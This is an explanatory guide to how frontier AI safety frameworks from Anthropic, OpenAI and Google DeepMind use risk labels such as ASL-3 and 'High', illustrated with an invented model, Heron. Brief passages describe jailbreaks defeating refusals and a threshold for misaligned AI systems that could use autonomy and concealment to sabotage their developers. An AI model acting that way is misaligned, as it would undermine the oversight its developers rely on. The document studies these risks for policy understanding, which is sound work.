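# What frontier AI risk labels describe: models, safeguards or deployments

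## Three things a risk label can describe

AI companies use the word "frontier" for the most capable current general-purpose models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Some of these abilities can be misused. A model that helps a biologist fix a failed experiment might also help someone who wants a weapon. Most of the large developers have therefore published a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to protections and to decisions about development and release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit METR that predates the 2026 revisions, lists twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

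These policies cover only severe harms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an event counts as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Other policies cover biased answers and everyday fraud.

Most readers never open a safety framework. They see only a risk label, which is a named level from the framework that someone has applied to a model, its safeguards or its release. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), OpenAI has "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has critical capability levels. When a new model is called "ASL-3" or "High", some readers think the label describes what the model can do, others think it describes the protections around the model, and others think it means the company has checked the model and found it safe to sell. These are separate facts that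 rest on different evidence, and any one of them can change without the others changing.

### From a test result to a release

The frameworks connect these facts in sequence. Testers measure what a model can do, and the developer turns their results into a capability finding. That finding determines which protection standard applies, and someone then takes those protections into account when deciding who gets the model and on what terms. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which launched Google DeepMind's framework, follows the same order, with "early warning" tests followed by a mitigation plan that takes the intended deployment into account. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, describes the steps in enough detail to follow them one at a time.

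A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger protections once a model has it. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. No automated test measures this directly, so OpenAI uses indirect tests, such as questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold.

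A capability finding is the developer's judgement on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test scores in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for further investigation through expert attempts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The scores alone don't settle the finding, because the group also considers how sound the tests were.

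Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use the highest settings, the best supporting software, and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, the company treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. A finding of "not reached" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a better-equipped attacker might bring out capabilities that the testers missed.

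A developer can also assign a model to a higher level without finding that it belongs there. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, committed the company to act as though a model had passed a threshold whenever it couldn't show that the model fell sufficiently short. From outside, this precautionary designation looks the same as a positive finding, although the developer may only have been unable to rule out that the model had passed the threshold.

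A protection standard is the set of safeguards and security measures that a framework requires or recommends at a given level. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a threshold determines when protections must increase, and the standard specifies the protections required. A standard usually covers both misuse by people who have access to the model and theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

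Not every finding calls for both halves, because the required protections depend on the type of danger as well as the level. Under that 2025 policy, a model able to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both halves at ASL-3. A model able to do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher needed only the security half, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI similarly requires misuse safeguards and security controls for a model rated "High" in biology, but only security controls for one rated "High" in AI self-improvement.

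The third thing a risk label can describe is a deployment decision, which is the decision to make a model available to certain users, through a certain product, under certain conditions. To inform this decision, OpenAI's staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for a particular deployment's safeguards, so a model by itself doesn't have one. A release can go ahead with some residual risk. Accepting that risk is part of the job OpenAI gives its leadership, and Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks it has identified.

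At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it, though the board may reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on the risk assessment and the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, whose explicit approval they need only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems already pose. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its version of this step "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

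That complaint partly applies to the others. Outside experts test models and comment on reports, and Anthropic has committed to external review in some circumstances, but a company still makes the judgements about its own product, from the finding to the release.

The chain can run more than once. OpenAI says the old reports can stop applying after changes such as letting customers retrain a model, publishing its weights or adding significant features. A label that was accurate at launch may therefore describe the product poorly six months later.

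### One finding, three deployments

Suppose a developer has a framework with numbered levels, and Level 3 in biology is roughly equivalent to OpenAI's "High", meaning that a model could give a novice real help with a known weapon. Its new model, Heron, scores 84 out of 100 on the automated biology tests, above the warning score of 70. Outside biologists then spend three weeks with a version that doesn't refuse requests, and they report that it would have gotten a beginner past several steps where beginners usually get stuck. The developer makes one finding, that Heron has reached the Level 3 threshold, and now wants to use the model in three ways.

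| | Public product | Vetted partners | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Anyone with an account | 200 researchers at a dozen vaccine laboratories | Employees |
| Filters on biology | All on | Mostly off, since they block legitimate work | Off for some research teams |
| Other protections | Training to refuse, monitoring, account bans | Identity checks, vetting of each project, logs | Access limits, logs, review of what the model does |
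| What could still go wrong | Somebody finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the refusals) and shares it | A researcher abuses the access, or loses a password to someone who does | An insider misuses the model, or the model does damage while working unattended |

Existing frameworks allow for the middle column. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one way to argue that a deployment is safe enough, on the grounds that the people given access will not use the model to cause the harm in question. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan under which vetting a partner makes up for loosened filters. That same month, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 deployment standard so that a system open to everyone had to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards, while internal use and sufficiently trusted users were subject to access controls and monitoring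 instead. Two deployments can therefore both meet "the ASL-3 standard" with quite different safeguards switched on.

Suppose a newspaper calls Heron "a Level 3 model". If that refers to the capability finding, it is true in all three columns because the underlying model is the same, but a reader can't tell from it whether the filters are on. If it refers to protections, the reader learns something about security, since measures against theft of the weights protect all three uses, but much less about misuse, because those protections differ between columns. If the reader takes it as permission to release, they will be misled, because no single permission covers all three uses. The developer could approve the public product and reject the partner programme, or do the reverse, and the label would be the same.

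It isn't even obvious which column is the riskiest, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the public product has 10 million users, one in a million of them wants to build a weapon, and the safeguards stop 99% of those who try. Of the 10 dangerous users, an average of 0.1 get through. Suppose there are also 200 partner researchers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of having the same intention, and nothing stops a dangerous one once inside. The average is then 0.02, a fifth of the public figure, even with most of the filters off. But if the vetting were ten times worse, so that one partner researcher in a thousand was dangerous, the average would be 0.2, twice the public figure.

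The sum is crude, since a trained virologist with bad intentions is more dangerous than a teenager with the same intentions, and the safeguards won't stop both equally often. Still, every number that determines the ranking describes a deployment, and the label includes none of them.

### The biosafety comparison

Biologists have had this problem for longer. Anthropic (2023) said it had loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in the first version of its policy on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The comparison is good, partly because biology has two scales where the early AI scheme had one.

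Risk groups classify organisms from 1, for agents not associated with disease in healthy adults, up to 4. Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4, but they classify the laboratory procedures, equipment and containment for a given piece of work. A Risk Group 3 organism does not automatically require a Biosafety Level 3 laboratory, though the matching numbers make that easy to assume. The University of Illinois warns its researchers that risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to biosafety levels" and relies on a risk assessment to determine how far the two agree in a given case.

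In the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the World Health Organization (WHO) blames the risk groups and biosafety levels in earlier editions for the "misconception" that an organism's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. WHO explains that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people doing it. For example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The organism is a hazard, and the risk depends on how likely an exposure is and what its consequences would be. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) takes a similar approach in *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory manual whose core principle is to assess the particular protocol.

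In AI, a capability finding corresponds to an organism's risk group, and a protection standard corresponds to a biosafety level. The deployment decision corresponds to a laboratory's decision about whether to proceed with the work, which the organism alone does not determine. WHO defines acceptable risk as risk that allows work to proceed, bearing in mind the work's expected benefit, and it tells laboratories to add controls or stop the work if the residual risk is too high.

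Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity in a footnote to its 2023 policy. It explained that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, as a biosafety level does, but that it was convenient in conversation to call a model "ASL-3" if its capabilities warranted those measures. This is roughly like calling a virus "BSL-3" instead of using the separate term "risk group". In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed the formal meaning to safeguards.

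The comparison has limits. Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built yet, so the company would have to act on parts of the scheme before it could specify the rest. Another limit matters more to someone reading a label: a biosafety level governs a room and the trained people who work in it, but a public AI product gives millions of strangers some use of a hazardous system, and the containment has to work while they use it.

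### Four questions for any label

Most of the confusion clears up if a reader puts four questions to a label before drawing anything from it.

1. What is it applied to? "Level 3" may be a name for what Heron can do, for the safeguards around it or for the terms of its release, and a headline rarely makes clear which.
2. How firm is the finding? The developer may have good evidence that the model reached the threshold, or it may only have failed to rule that out. Where the finding is "not reached", the thing to ask about is elicitation.
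3. Which protections are in force? A standard on paper may allow different safeguards for different users, and its two halves, misuse and theft, need separate answers.
4. Which deployment is meant? Heron with all its filters on and Heron in a vaccine laboratory share a capability finding and little else, so a claim about residual risk has to name the users, the product and the conditions.

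## Reading Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the meaning of "ASL-3" changed over that time. In the first version, it refers to both a kind of model and a set of safeguards. From October 2024, it refers only to the safeguards a model must have once it reaches certain capabilities. Since February 2026, it has referred to the safeguards Anthropic already runs. The meaning of "an ASL-3 model" therefore depends on when the phrase was written.

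### Version 1.0: one name for a model and its safeguards

The 2023 policy set out the levels in a table. Each row listed a level's dangerous capabilities, the measures Anthropic needed before storing such a model's weights, and the measures it needed before anyone used the model. "ASL-3" therefore named both a capability threshold and the protection standard for models that reached it.

In the body of the policy, Anthropic used ASL names for safety measures, but also for models and their capabilities. It listed ASL-2 among its commitments as the "security and safety measures we commit to take" with current models, and listed ASL-3 directly below as a "set of dangerous capabilities" together with the matching measures. Two pages later, it defined ASL-2 as "models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe". The footnote attached to that sentence reserves "ASL-N" primarily for safety measures,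 which is inconsistent with defining ASL-2 as a class of models.

Anthropic also formally defined "an ASL-3 model" and classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. Version 1.0 therefore classified both models and safeguards, despite the preference stated in the footnote.

A model was ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it could complete half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of autonomous replication (copying itself and gathering resources without human help). It still counted if it needed further training to do so, as long as that training cost less than 1% as much as the original. Adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests, could not lower its level. Anthropic wanted the level to reflect the model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", since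 a thief with the weights could train the refusals away.

Changes in the outside world could still alter a model's level, because Anthropic measured the levels against a baseline of existing risk. It allowed for a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if, for example, defences against biological attack improved, but not because other companies had equally dangerous models. So even when "ASL-3" described a model, it described the model's effect on the world at a particular time, and the same weights could in principle carry a different label a few years later.

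### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: a name for safeguards

In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two meanings by defining an "ASL Standard" as "a set of technical and operational measures" and moving the dangerous abilities into their own list of capability thresholds. In the changelog, Anthropic noted that the term ASL had "previously also referred to models" and explained that it made the change to match safeguards to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". Under version 1.0, a model that met either test had needed everything in the ASL-3 row, including protections against a danger it might not pose.

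Suppose a model completes 60% of the 2023 autonomy tasks but gives someone trying to build a weapon no more help than a textbook would. In 2023 it would have been an ASL-3 model. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this kind of autonomy into a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but doesn't by itself raise the required standard. The company had decided that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. The same model would now fall under the ASL-2 Standard.

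Anthropic also changed how it treated cyberattacks. In 2023, the expert testing it required before deploying an ASL-3 model had to cover cybersecurity. From October 2024, it listed advanced hacking ability for "ongoing assessment", with no threshold and no standard of its own. Readers can infer very little about a model's hacking ability from an ASL-2 label from this period.

Strictly speaking, no model is ASL-3 under versions 2.0 to 2.2. "An ASL-3 model" is shorthand for a model that requires the ASL-3 Standard or that Anthropic protects to that standard. Readers can still infer something about the model's capability from the label. In the glossary to version 2.2, Anthropic described the ASL-3 Standard as what applies "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". This is a weaker condition than the 2023 definition, which required the model to be able to do something dangerous.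 From 2024, it was enough that Anthropic couldn't show the model fell well short of that ability.

These versions also required Anthropic to test again when it moved a model up to ASL-3 safeguards, to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4. "Protected under ASL-3" therefore meant that Anthropic had ruled out the higher capability thresholds for that model but could not rule out the lower one. These rules were in force when Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections, in May 2025.

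Anthropic numbers both its capability thresholds and its safeguard standards, and the numbers don't always match. It split the thresholds more finely in March 2025, and version 2.2 lists four. CBRN-3 (help for novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) requires the ASL-3 standards, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 (help to state weapons programmes) to require ASL-4. But AI R&D-4 (doing an entry-level researcher's work) requires ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 (a dramatic acceleration of AI progress) requires at least ASL-4 security. A headline that turned "reaches AI R&D-4" into "reaches ASL-4" would overstate the required security by one level and mistake a capability for a set of safeguards.

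In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it had models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The 2023 scheme had defined the levels in order, one at a time. By March 2025 the company expected a model to reach different thresholds at different times, so a single number per model is a poor summary.

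Version 2.2 narrowed the list of attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop. The list had previously left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now left out all sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have access to the systems that process the model weights or can request it. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers mostly didn't depend on theft. That may be right, but a model that "met ASL-3 security" after 14 May 2025 had met a slightly easier test than the same label required before.

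### Version 3.0 onward: what Appendix B keeps

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic built its new recommendations around developers making a strong case for safety "rather than AI Safety Levels", and moved the levels to an appendix. In version 3.4, "Appendix B: Notes on ASLs" is a single paragraph. Anthropic writes there that it still uses the levels to refer to "*present* levels of risk mitigations", meaning those it maintains for existing models. For future capabilities, it has found a list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make and the attackers the argument should cover.

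That paragraph slightly oversimplifies the earlier editions. Anthropic describes them as defining the levels through specific lists of required controls, which fits the 2023 edition well. By October 2024, however, Anthropic had already replaced much of the ASL-3 list with outcomes it had to demonstrate, so the shift from lists to arguments was well under way. The 2026 edition is the first that doesn't name a higher standard for the next dangerous capability.

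The table of thresholds in version 3.4 supports this. "ASL-3 protections" appear in the column for Anthropic's own plans. For a model that could help a novice make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, the company will "maintain or improve on" them. For a model that could help an expert team make a new kind, it will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. The row on automated AI research lists projects instead of an ASL, and no row requires ASL-4. The "RAND SL4" in the column of industry-wide recommendations is a security level from a separate scale by the research organisation RAND. It covers only protection against theft and is not the same as ASL-4.

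Version 3.4 removes the upper limit on the capabilities that the ASL-3 label can cover. Suppose Heron, the invented model that could give a novice real help with a known weapon, has a successor that can raise a team of new biology PhDs close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. Under version 2.2, the successor would cross the CBRN-4 threshold, for which Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards. Under version 3.4, the company could protect it with a stronger and broader form of its ASL-3 protections, and both models would then be "under ASL-3 protections".

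| If somebody wrote "Heron is an ASL-3 model" in... | "ASL-3" would name | The reader could infer about Heron's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| late 2023 (version 1.0) | A class of models, and the measures they need | It can do at least one of two dangerous things, and lacks the abilities that merit ASL-4 |
| mid-2025 (version 2.2) | A deployment standard, a security standard or both | Anthropic could not rule out a threshold that needs ASL-3, and did rule out those that need ASL-4 |
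| late 2026 (version 3.4) | The protections Anthropic maintains for existing models | Probably that it could help a novice with a known weapon, or that Anthropic can't exclude this; there is no upper limit |

### Why Anthropic stopped writing new levels

One of Anthropic's reasons, stated in version 3.0, was that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or on which protections would then be enough. In 2024, Anthropic would have had to guess what an ASL-4 Standard should require, because the models it would apply to had not been built.

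Anthropic's other reason is that the earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company came to see this as a collective action problem, because if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone.

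In version 2.2, a model above a threshold had to meet the corresponding standard. In version 3.4, the label describes the safeguards Anthropic has and intends to maintain, while the more demanding standard for each threshold appears in the column of recommendations. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a related complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

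The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because a footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In 2026, the reasoning behind this exception became part of the policy's basic design.

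The harder objection is that safety arguments are difficult to check. An outsider with enough access can see whether a listed control is in place, but someone has to judge whether an argument is adequate. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, ideally under national regulation. Until that happens, a company that adopts this approach is mostly judging its own arguments, and its labels carry less information than a list of controls would.

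### The thresholds in version 3.4

The levels now only name safeguards, so a reader who wants to know what a model can do has to look at the thresholds. Version 3.4 of the policy has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research and development. Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models, abbreviate the two weapons thresholds to CB-1 and CB-2, but the policy doesn't use these abbreviations. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a finding that a model is below all four doesn't show how well it can hack.

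**CB-1** covers non-novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3, but it drops radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic damage.

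**CB-2** covers novel weapons. When Anthropic introduced it in February 2026, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to produce weapons whose damage went "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, from May 2026, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity is now a barrier to new weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. With the model, the team could take a new agent from design to deployment without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

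Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the threat more closely. The revision lowered the required damage from far greater than that of COVID-19 to comparable with it, but raised the required help from significant to enough to replace a rare specialist. A model that saves an expert team months of work on an exceptionally destructive weapon, but can't do the part that needs the world-leading specialist, could therefore count as over the threshold in April and under it in June. Two statements that a model "has not reached CB-2" are comparable only if both were made before the revision of 26 May 2026 or both after it.

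The threshold for **misaligned AI systems** differs in kind because it depends partly on how a system is used, which the table's column heading, "Capability or usage threshold", allows for. A system meets it when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for concealment, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Only the capacity for autonomy and concealment is purely a fact about the model. The same model could meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps train its successors, but not in a customer-service product. Anthropic therefore has to look at the deployment before it can make the capability finding, so the finding is partly tied to the deployment decision.

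**Automated R&D** has given Anthropic the most trouble. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept the one for acceleration, so later findings on "AI R&D" use a much higher threshold than those from 2025. The written case about misaligned goals that accompanied the old threshold remains in the row on misaligned systems.

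The definition of acceleration has also changed. Version 2.2 measured it by effective training compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' progress in one year meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 kept the idea of fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve.

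Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five.
- It observes or expects progress at double the rate, measured both against the rate it would expect and against the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to lead to still more acceleration.

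The July revision settled whether AI crosses the threshold by doubling the rate of progress only relative to what it would have been without AI. Suppose effective compute normally grows by a factor of 9 each year. Doubling that rate means two years' growth in one, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose the easy improvements run out, so that growth would slow to a factor of 3 a year without AI help, but AI systems doing research keep it at 9. AI has doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the overall rate has not changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate could stay steady. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

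This affects how to read the news from November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If METR compared actual progress with what it would have been without AI, its finding resembles the flat-trend case and wouldn't be enough alone to meet the threshold, even though it sounds similar. In the same report, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention. His statement bears on the replacement test but doesn't settle the acceleration test.

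A few days earlier, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. "Activated part of the policy" is even vaguer than "an ASL-3 model". It might refer to a threshold, an external review, or one of the commitments that depend on what competitors do, which have very different implications. If it means the research threshold, the models concerned count as "highly capable" under the policy, which brings stricter external review requirements and applies some of the commitments about competitors. The models would not move to a new ASL, because version 3.4 has no level for them to move to.

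### How a Risk Report differs from a level

In versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two documents supported a model's level. A Capability Report argued that the model was far enough from the next threshold, and a Safeguards Report argued that its protections met the standard. Each led to a yes-or-no decision. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published Risk Reports, which describe risk in degrees.

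A Risk Report covers what the label "ASL-3" leaves out. For each threat, Anthropic promises to present evidence on what its models can do and how they behave, what safeguards are in place and how well they work, and the risk that remains. It also promises to discuss whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds and, where it matters, whether it meets the protections it recommends for the whole industry, which it may not. The report then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

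People attach a level to one model, but a Risk Report covers Anthropic's models and actions as of a particular date, up to 30 days before publication. It includes every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. The sentence "Anthropic's Risk Report found the risk to be low" therefore describes the whole company's operations on that date, and it may not cover a model released the following month.

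Anthropic publishes reports every three to six months rather than with each release. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. The safeguards it describes can change between reports, but Anthropic undertakes either to keep to its description or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report.

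Unlike a label, a Risk Report includes reasoning that outsiders can dispute. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that a public reader couldn't properly judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Reviewers comment on the quality of the analysis, any disagreements they have and whether the omissions are reasonable. According to thezvi's summary of one such exchange, METR questioned a Risk Report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

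## Reading OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI has used the word "high" in two ways. In its first safety framework, from December 2023, "high" was a risk score that safeguards could lower, and OpenAI would not release a model that still scored high with safeguards in place. Since April 2025, "High" has been a capability threshold. A model that crosses it remains High regardless of its safeguards, and OpenAI may release it once those safeguards are good enough.

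### December 2023: two scores for one model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It graded each as low, medium, high or critical. It called these grades "risk levels" but defined them by what a model could do. In persuasion, for example, a model was low if its writing persuaded people about as well as a low-quality article, medium if it matched an op-ed from a reputable newspaper, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

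Each model had two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers tried to elicit the worst behavior they could from the model without safeguards, using tailored prompts and versions they had trained further for the particular misuse. For the post-mitigation score, they ran the same tests with the model's safeguards in place. OpenAI planned to show both scores side by side in a regularly updated Scorecard.

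The company used the two scores for different decisions. A high pre-mitigation score meant tighter security against theft of the weights. The post-mitigation score governed release, and only a model at "medium" or below could go out. (A separate rule allowed further development only at "high" or below.)

Heron, the invented model, could give a novice real help with a known weapon. In 2023, OpenAI's high level for CBRN threats included help that would let someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create such a threat. Heron therefore scores high before mitigation. Following OpenAI's rules, its developer tightens security and holds back the release while it trains Heron to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters. When testers rerun the tests, Heron no longer gets beginners past the steps where they get stuck, but it still gives experienced specialists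 some useful help. That is roughly the definition of medium, so the developer may now release it.

OpenAI's framework includes a similar scenario about persuasion. In it, a newly trained model scores high, and the company secures the weights against likely thieves such as foreign disinformation groups. Safeguards bring the score down to medium, an outside audit confirms the result, and the company approves the release.

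One newspaper could call Heron "high risk" and another could call it "medium risk", and both would be quoting the Scorecard correctly. The developer could release Heron only because the second score was medium. If the safeguards had worked less well and that score had also been high, the rule would have barred the release.

### Why OpenAI gave up the second score

In the changelog to the April 2025 version, OpenAI called its old practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the old approach to misuse safeguards "deeply confused".

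Suppose Heron gets 84 out of 100 on the biology tests without safeguards and 9 with them, because it refuses almost every question. Its knowledge of biology is the same in both cases, so the 75-point difference measures how reliably it refuses these particular questions. Anyone who finds a working jailbreak gets the 84-point model back. OpenAI also intended to test the worst known case of the safeguarded model, so its testers would have looked for jailbreaks. But a small team might spend three weeks without finding a jailbreak that one of millions of users might find in the first month after release.

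The second score also couldn't properly reflect safeguards that act on people. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted parties could be enough to bring it down to medium. But the model would give a vetted researcher and a stranger the same answer to the same question, so repeating the test would still produce an 84. OpenAI would have had to lower the score because of who the users were, which the test doesn't measure. Monitoring and account bans raise the same problem, since they often catch someone after the model has answered.

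OpenAI resolved this in 2025 by separating capability from risk. It wrote in the changelog that safeguards take many forms and that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability". Safeguards can lower the chance that anyone uses a model for harm even if the model keeps all its dangerous knowledge.

### April 2025: a threshold with a condition attached

Version 2 has only two levels. A model reaches High if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if they pose a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, ties both levels to "specific operational commitments". A model at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it is deployed, and one at Critical must meet further requirements during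 development.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What "high" describes | A level of risk, scored with and without safeguards | A capability threshold |
| Whether safeguards can remove it | Yes, from the second score | No |
| What it means for release | No release while the second score is high | Release allowed once safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Heron on release day | High before mitigation, medium after | High |

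The wording changed more than the practice. Under both versions, a developer has to judge Heron's safeguards adequate before releasing it. Under the 2023 version, the developer expressed that judgement by lowering a score, and since 2025 it has had to make a separate argument about the safeguards. But someone who remembers that OpenAI "won't release high-risk models" may take a later announcement that it has released a High one to mean that a safeguard failed or the company broke its rule, when neither need have happened.

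Under the 2023 rule, a safeguarded model could do no more than the written definition of "medium" allowed, so an outsider could at least have tried to check whether it complied. The newer standard, "sufficiently minimize," is harder to check because it has no figure and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applies it case by case.

OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium", saying that those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That's an odd description of "medium", which had been the highest level at which it would release a model, although "medium or below" means the same as "below high", so only the line between medium and high affected a release. Readers still lost some detail, because a model described only as below High may be no more useful to a would-be attacker than a textbook, or may fall just short of the threshold.

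Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) still describes the company as deciding whether "risks" reach the high or critical levels, as in the 2023 framework. In the 2025 framework, the levels apply to capabilities, and OpenAI assesses the remaining risk separately for each deployment.

### What a model must be able to do

The 2025 thresholds cover three areas. A model can be High in one and below High in the others, so the label "a High model" is incomplete unless it includes the area.

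| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables the novice to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the CDC's Class A (high mortality, spreads easily); or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
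| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human intervention; or devises and carries out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal |
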